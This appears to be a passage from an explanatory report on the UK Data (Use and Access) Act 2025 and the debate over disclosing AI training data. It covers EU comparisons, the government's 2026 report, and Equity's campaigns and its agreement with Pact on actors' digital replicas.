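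Lord Freyberg offered a counterexample to the claim that disclosure on this scale was impossible. LAION, a public dataset used to train image generators, documents more than five billion images, and companies run services that search it for the works of particular rights holders. This shows that a developer can make a very large collection of images searchable, but not that it is easy to do the same for text assembled from many sources or for datasets whose owners want to keep them confidential.

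Ayesha Bhatti, head of UK and EU digital policy at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to disclosure more directly. She argued that the amendments would limit access to data and so thwart the Bill's purpose, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*. A duty to disclose would not itself stop anyone from using data, but it could deter developers from using material they had no licence for, which was what Kidron's supporters wanted.

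The EU has since provided a partial test of a disclosure requirement. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Bryant told MPs in May 2025 that the EU was struggling to draw up its rules, but the European Commission published a template for the summary that July. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including licensed, user and synthetic data. For scraped material, they must list the top 10% of domains by volume of content scraped. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The summary does not identify individual works.

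The duty took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and the Act gave the Commission no power to fine providers until August 2026. Compliance in the first year therefore depended largely on goodwill and is weak evidence of what developers will do when they can be fined. In July 2025, before the duty took effect, a broad coalition of creators' and rights holders' organisations said that the template and the accompanying code of practice were a missed opportunity and did not deliver what the Act had promised.

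Their disappointment is understandable. An actor who read an audiobook might find the publisher's website in a developer's list, but would not learn whether the developer had taken that recording. If the site fell outside the top 10%, the list would not include it. Major developers have kept releasing models in the EU, which counts against the claim that any disclosure duty would drive them out. But the EU summary is far less demanding than 49B, so Jones's doubts about identifying individual works remain largely untested.

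### The rest of the Bill and the elected House

By June ministers were relying heavily on the argument that delay was harmful. Jones told peers that the dispute was holding up new offences on intimate deepfakes, data schemes that businesses wanted, and the EU's decision on data adequacy. An adequacy decision lets personal data flow from the EU to another country without extra legal safeguards, and the UK's was due for renewal in 2025. The Bill would also let coroners require online companies to preserve a dead child's data, the measure for bereaved parents that Kidron had championed.

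Ministers also made an argument about democracy. Bryant said that both main parties had promised at the election to bring back a broadly similar bill, that neither had mentioned copyright, and that the Lords were now blocking the Commons from keeping that promise. Kidron's supporters accepted that the Commons should prevail in the end, but thought it should first answer them on the substance. After the Commons rejected 49B on financial grounds, Kidron complained that the government had used "procedure rather than policy", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*. On 4 June she told peers that the Bill's fate was "entirely, 100%, in the hands of the Commons", according to Hansard. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked which cabinet minister would take responsibility if the government let the Bill fall. Jones replied by restating the primacy of the Commons.

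The argument did persuade Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who had promised to support Kidron's amendment on 19 May (Hansard, 2025). On 4 June he sided with the government on this issue for the first time, for three reasons (Parallel Parliament). He said the Bill was "perilously close" to being lost, along with its measures on adequacy, coroners and deepfakes. He also argued that it was time to listen to the elected House, because the Bill was a manifesto commitment and had repeatedly passed the Commons. Finally, he said the government had moved a little by promising to report sooner and to deal with AI and copyright comprehensively. He still thought ministers had handled the issue "appallingly". Lord Berkeley replied that nobody was trying to defeat the Bill, since Kidron had already called this her last stand.

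A few weeks of ping-pong did not harm the UK's data adequacy status, although losing the Bill altogether might have. In June 2025 the European Commission extended its existing adequacy decisions by six months to give the UK time to finish the legislation, and that December it renewed them until 2031. The government's constitutional argument held up better, because Kidron and Berkeley both eventually gave way, without accepting that the government was right about disclosure.

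## What the Act required and what has happened since

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, eight days after Lord Berkeley withdrew his amendment. Sections 135 to 137, which cover copyright and AI, place duties only on the government and do not require AI developers to disclose anything.

### Three documents from the government

Part 7 of the Act gave ministers nine months to publish a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI systems and an economic impact assessment of the consultation's four options. For the report, they had to consider those options and any alternatives they thought appropriate. They also had to publish a progress statement within six months.

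The law firm Northridge Law noted that the report had to include proposals on developers' disclosure of information, technical standards, developers' access to data, licensing and enforcement. But a "proposal" could be as modest as a plan to hold more talks. At least one law firm wrongly reported that the government had promised draft legislation, which only the rejected amendment 49F would have required. Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) correctly told clients that Kidron's transparency proposals were not in the final text.

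The government made its progress statement on 15 December 2025, three days before the deadline. According to the text on Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers promised that the report would cover transparency, licensing, enforcement and digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice), but did not say what they would propose.

By then officials had begun a series of four technical working groups, one of them on transparency. Its members generally agreed that disclosure should support licensing and enforcement, but disagreed about how detailed it should be. Some, particularly from the creative industries, wanted developers to keep detailed records that rights holders could consult when needed. Others thought this was too much to ask of small developers. Peers and ministers had disagreed about the same thing in May.

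In March 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for mandatory transparency after holding its own inquiry. The committee can only make recommendations. The government said it would consider the findings carefully, but its own report that month did not propose making transparency mandatory.

### The government's report of March 2026

Ministers published the report and the impact assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that ministers no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. Creative businesses had called the opt-out impractical. Many technology developers disliked it too, because they expected so many rights holders to opt out that the exception would be of little use.

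The report left open the possibility of some exceptions. Ministers said they would gather evidence on alternatives, including a narrower exception for scientific research or for public-interest uses such as online safety. They would not change copyright law until they were confident that reform would help both the economy and the public. The existing law therefore stayed in place for performers, as Equity wanted, but without the means of enforcing it that Equity had also asked for.

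Of those who answered the relevant consultation questions, 81% preferred Option 1, which would require a licence in all cases, and over 90% said developers should disclose the sources of their training material. People chose whether to respond, most responses came from the creative side, and many followed template letters, so these figures do not measure public opinion. The law firm Wiggin said input transparency was the issue with the greatest consensus. Technology companies also supported transparency in principle, but they wanted it to be high-level and led by industry, whereas the creative industries wanted a legal requirement.

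Ministers accepted much of the campaigners' reasoning. They acknowledged that creators often do not know whether their works are in a training dataset, and that finding out through litigation can be expensive. They also thought greater transparency would encourage licensing more than tightening the existing copyright exceptions would. They now treated disclosure as part of Option 1, after BECS had complained that the option lacked it.

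They also accepted that British disclosure rules modelled on those of the EU or California could affect models developed abroad, although Kyle had warned MPs a year earlier about the limits of UK law. Since January 2026, California has required generative AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, covering who owns them and whether they contain copyrighted material.

Even so, the government proposed only to work with industry and other experts on "best practice on input transparency", and to watch how other countries' rules worked. This might inform later legislation. Voluntary guidance could help developers who are willing to disclose but unsure how. It is unlikely to persuade developers who have used work without permission, because disclosure would invite claims against them.

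Opponents of a stricter rule objected mainly to its cost. Developers said that a single item may contain several works with different owners, and that not everything they collect ends up in training. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, doubted that software could identify individual works accurately, and said small firms could not afford to check by hand. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, replied that documentation is not unduly burdensome with the right tools, and that its best-documented datasets are also the most downloaded. But the people who publish datasets there have already chosen to be open, so their experience is weaker evidence of the cost to a company that has kept poor records of what it scraped.

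The UK government presented the impact assessment as an illustration of likely costs and benefits, and listed areas where more evidence was needed. Ministers had told Parliament in 2025 to wait for this work before legislating, and once it was finished they cited gaps in the evidence as a reason to wait longer.

Some respondents had suggested a compromise with two levels of disclosure. Developers would publish a general list of their sources, and would give details of individual works to a rights holder who was checking for a specific breach. The second part could work like a subject access request, which lets people demand the data an organisation holds on them. The compromise would combine something like the EU's public summary with the private disclosure in amendment 49D. The government described the idea without adopting it. Its usefulness to actors would depend on who could request the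 details. The government's term, "right holders", is broader than the "copyright owners" in Kidron's texts and could include performers, but ministers did not say so explicitly.

Equity welcomed the government's retreat from the opt-out. Ministers also agreed that realistic AI impersonation created new risks for artists and the public, and promised to consider a new "digital replica or personality right", which Equity had wanted in some form since 2022.

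### The petition for a disclosure duty

On 29 April 2026, Parliament's website published Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for the duty that the Act had left out. It asked the government to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. By 12 August it had passed 10,000 signatures, which obliges the government to reply. Some time after the government replied, the petition had 10,812 signatures, far short of the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate. It was due to close on 29 October.

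The Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade replied on 27 August that it was reviewing how creators could control the use of their work online, including through best practice on transparency. It was asking what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. The results would inform whether government had a role at all, "including consideration of proposals such as the statutory transparency duty".

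So ministers had neither rejected a duty nor moved towards one. They gave no date for finishing the review and were asking largely the same questions as in the 2024 consultation.

The next known step was a planned consultation on digital replicas, which concerns imitation rather than training. At the end of November, under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the culture department said the consultation would begin before the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the government had not announced a duty to disclose training data.

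### Equity's threat of mass data requests

Before the government's report came out, Equity took a motion on AI to the TUC and co-published a report, *Brave New World*, with other creators' organisations to press for consent and licensing. In October 2025, Fleming threatened to organise large numbers of subject access requests from members, which would use data protection law to question technology and entertainment companies directly. The threat came during a controversy over Tilly Norwood, a synthetic character whose makers promoted it as an actress.

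Recordings of an identifiable person's face or voice are normally personal data, so performers can use this route more easily than most creators. A novelist's book is protected by copyright, but most of its text is not personal data about the novelist. For an actor, a request would work as follows:

1. The actor, or Equity with the actor's authority, writes to a company and asks what personal data it holds. It helps to name particular recordings or web addresses.
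2. The company may ask for proof of identity. If it holds a lot of data, it may also ask the actor to be more specific.
3. The company searches its records. Here the 2025 Act did change the law, though not in the way Equity wanted: it wrote into statute that a person is entitled only to what a "reasonable and proportionate" search can find.
4. The company normally has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. It must say whether it is using the actor's data and, if so, provide a copy. It must also explain why it is using the data, where it got them if it knows, and who has received them, or at least what kinds of recipient.
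5. If the company refuses or gives a poor answer, the actor can complain to the data protection regulator or ask a court to order it to comply.

The Kidron amendments would have given no right to detailed information to the voice actor whose audiobook a crawler copied. The actor can, however, make a subject access request without the publisher's help, and can also send one to the publisher. If the publisher has licensed the recording to an AI company, the publisher's answer should at least mention AI companies as a type of recipient. Such a request might have uncovered the deals that Equity asked producers about in February 2025.

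In other ways a request is much weaker. The actor must guess which company to ask, and each reply covers only one person and one company. A developer with millions of unlabelled audio files may say that it cannot tell which contain the actor's voice. The law does not generally require it to collect more information to find out, although the actor can supply details that make a match possible. If the developer deleted the recording after training, it may have no copy to hand over. It may also withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's rights, and a foreign company may dispute that UK data law covers its training.

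Amendment 49B, by contrast, would have required developers to publish information without waiting for individual requests, and they could not have replied that they were unable to find a particular work. Neither method would have shown whether the copying was unlawful.

Mass requests also put pressure on companies, because each one takes staff time to answer. Fleming hoped this would make companies more willing to negotiate collective agreements. That motive carries a legal risk, because a company can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded", and the regulator's guidance gives the example of someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Equity would therefore need members who really wanted the answers, and it could not safely offer to withdraw the requests in bargaining. It is unclear how many requests members eventually sent, or whether any revealed that a developer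 had trained on a performance.

### The ballot and the agreement with Pact

Equity had more leverage over producers, who need actors to turn up for work. In December 2025 it asked members working in film and television whether they would refuse to be digitally scanned on set to secure AI protections. Producers can use such scans to build a replica of an actor. The Independent's *UK actors send firm message over AI usage* reported that more than 7,700 performers were eligible to vote. On a turnout of 75.1%, 99.6% said they would refuse, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). That is roughly 5,800 votes, about two dozen of them against.

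The ballot was indicative, so it tested opinion but did not authorise industrial action. It was still much stronger evidence of members' views than the small 2022 survey. Morning Star reported that Pact then met a deadline to improve its offer, and that Fleming credited the members' vote. Fleming warned that Equity would hold a statutory ballot, the kind needed for a lawful strike, if Pact did not give actors the protections they needed.

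Equity could cite two other agreements from 2026. In June its members approved terms for programmes made for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, in a deal that Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* described as a major new agreement. Producers would need an actor's informed consent before digitally recreating or reusing a performance. In the United States, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won stronger protections on digital replicas, including consent for dubbing and rules on keeping replicas secure. In a statement published by The Canary (2026), Equity called these terms a "floor" for its own talks with Pact.

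Equity and Pact announced their agreement in mid-November 2026. Nearly 8,000 members could vote on it, and Equity recommended that they accept. If they did, it would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029 and raise minimum fees by 9% for television and by about 24% for the most expensive films. Fleming called the agreement's AI terms "the best AI provisions in the business" (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*).

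Those terms mostly concern replicas. EconoTimes, citing the Guardian, reported that producers would need an actor's permission for each project that used a replica, and would have to pay for the use. They would also have to restrict access to the replica, and could not use it during a strike where the actor's consent was required. Equity did not secure a contractual safeguard on deleting replicas, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

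Equity had asked for producers to obtain informed consent for AI training, but did not win this requirement. The union told members that the offer contained no explicit protection against the use of their performances to train AI systems. This does not mean that actors agreed to such use. Under the offer, BECS can still argue that Equity's standard agreements do not transfer training rights, and producers can argue that they do, possibly until the end of 2029.

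Pact backed the Kidron amendments in 2025 but a year later had still not accepted Equity's demand for consent to training. Both positions fit its members' interests, because disclosure by developers could bring producers licence fees, whereas a consent clause would let actors block the licences producers wanted to sell or set a price for them. Pact was also wary of disclosure when it affected producers. It told the government's consultation that labels on AI-made content should be required only where there was a real risk of harm, and gave AI tools that alter actors' appearance as an example of what was impractical to label.

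The members' ballot closed on 30 November, and its result had not emerged by early December. That day, Equity published an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, signed by Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and, by the union's count, more than 5,000 members. The letter accused AI companies of "industrial-scale theft" of artistic works for training, but its main demand was for personality rights. Under Equity's proposal, everyone could object to unauthorised replicas, and professional performers could license their appearance, voice and movements for agreed uses and periods. John Enser, a media lawyer at the firm CMS, told reporters that performers currently have "no direct protections" against replicas. Enser added that cloning an actor's voice probably infringes intellectual property rights, but that a film studio may own those rights.
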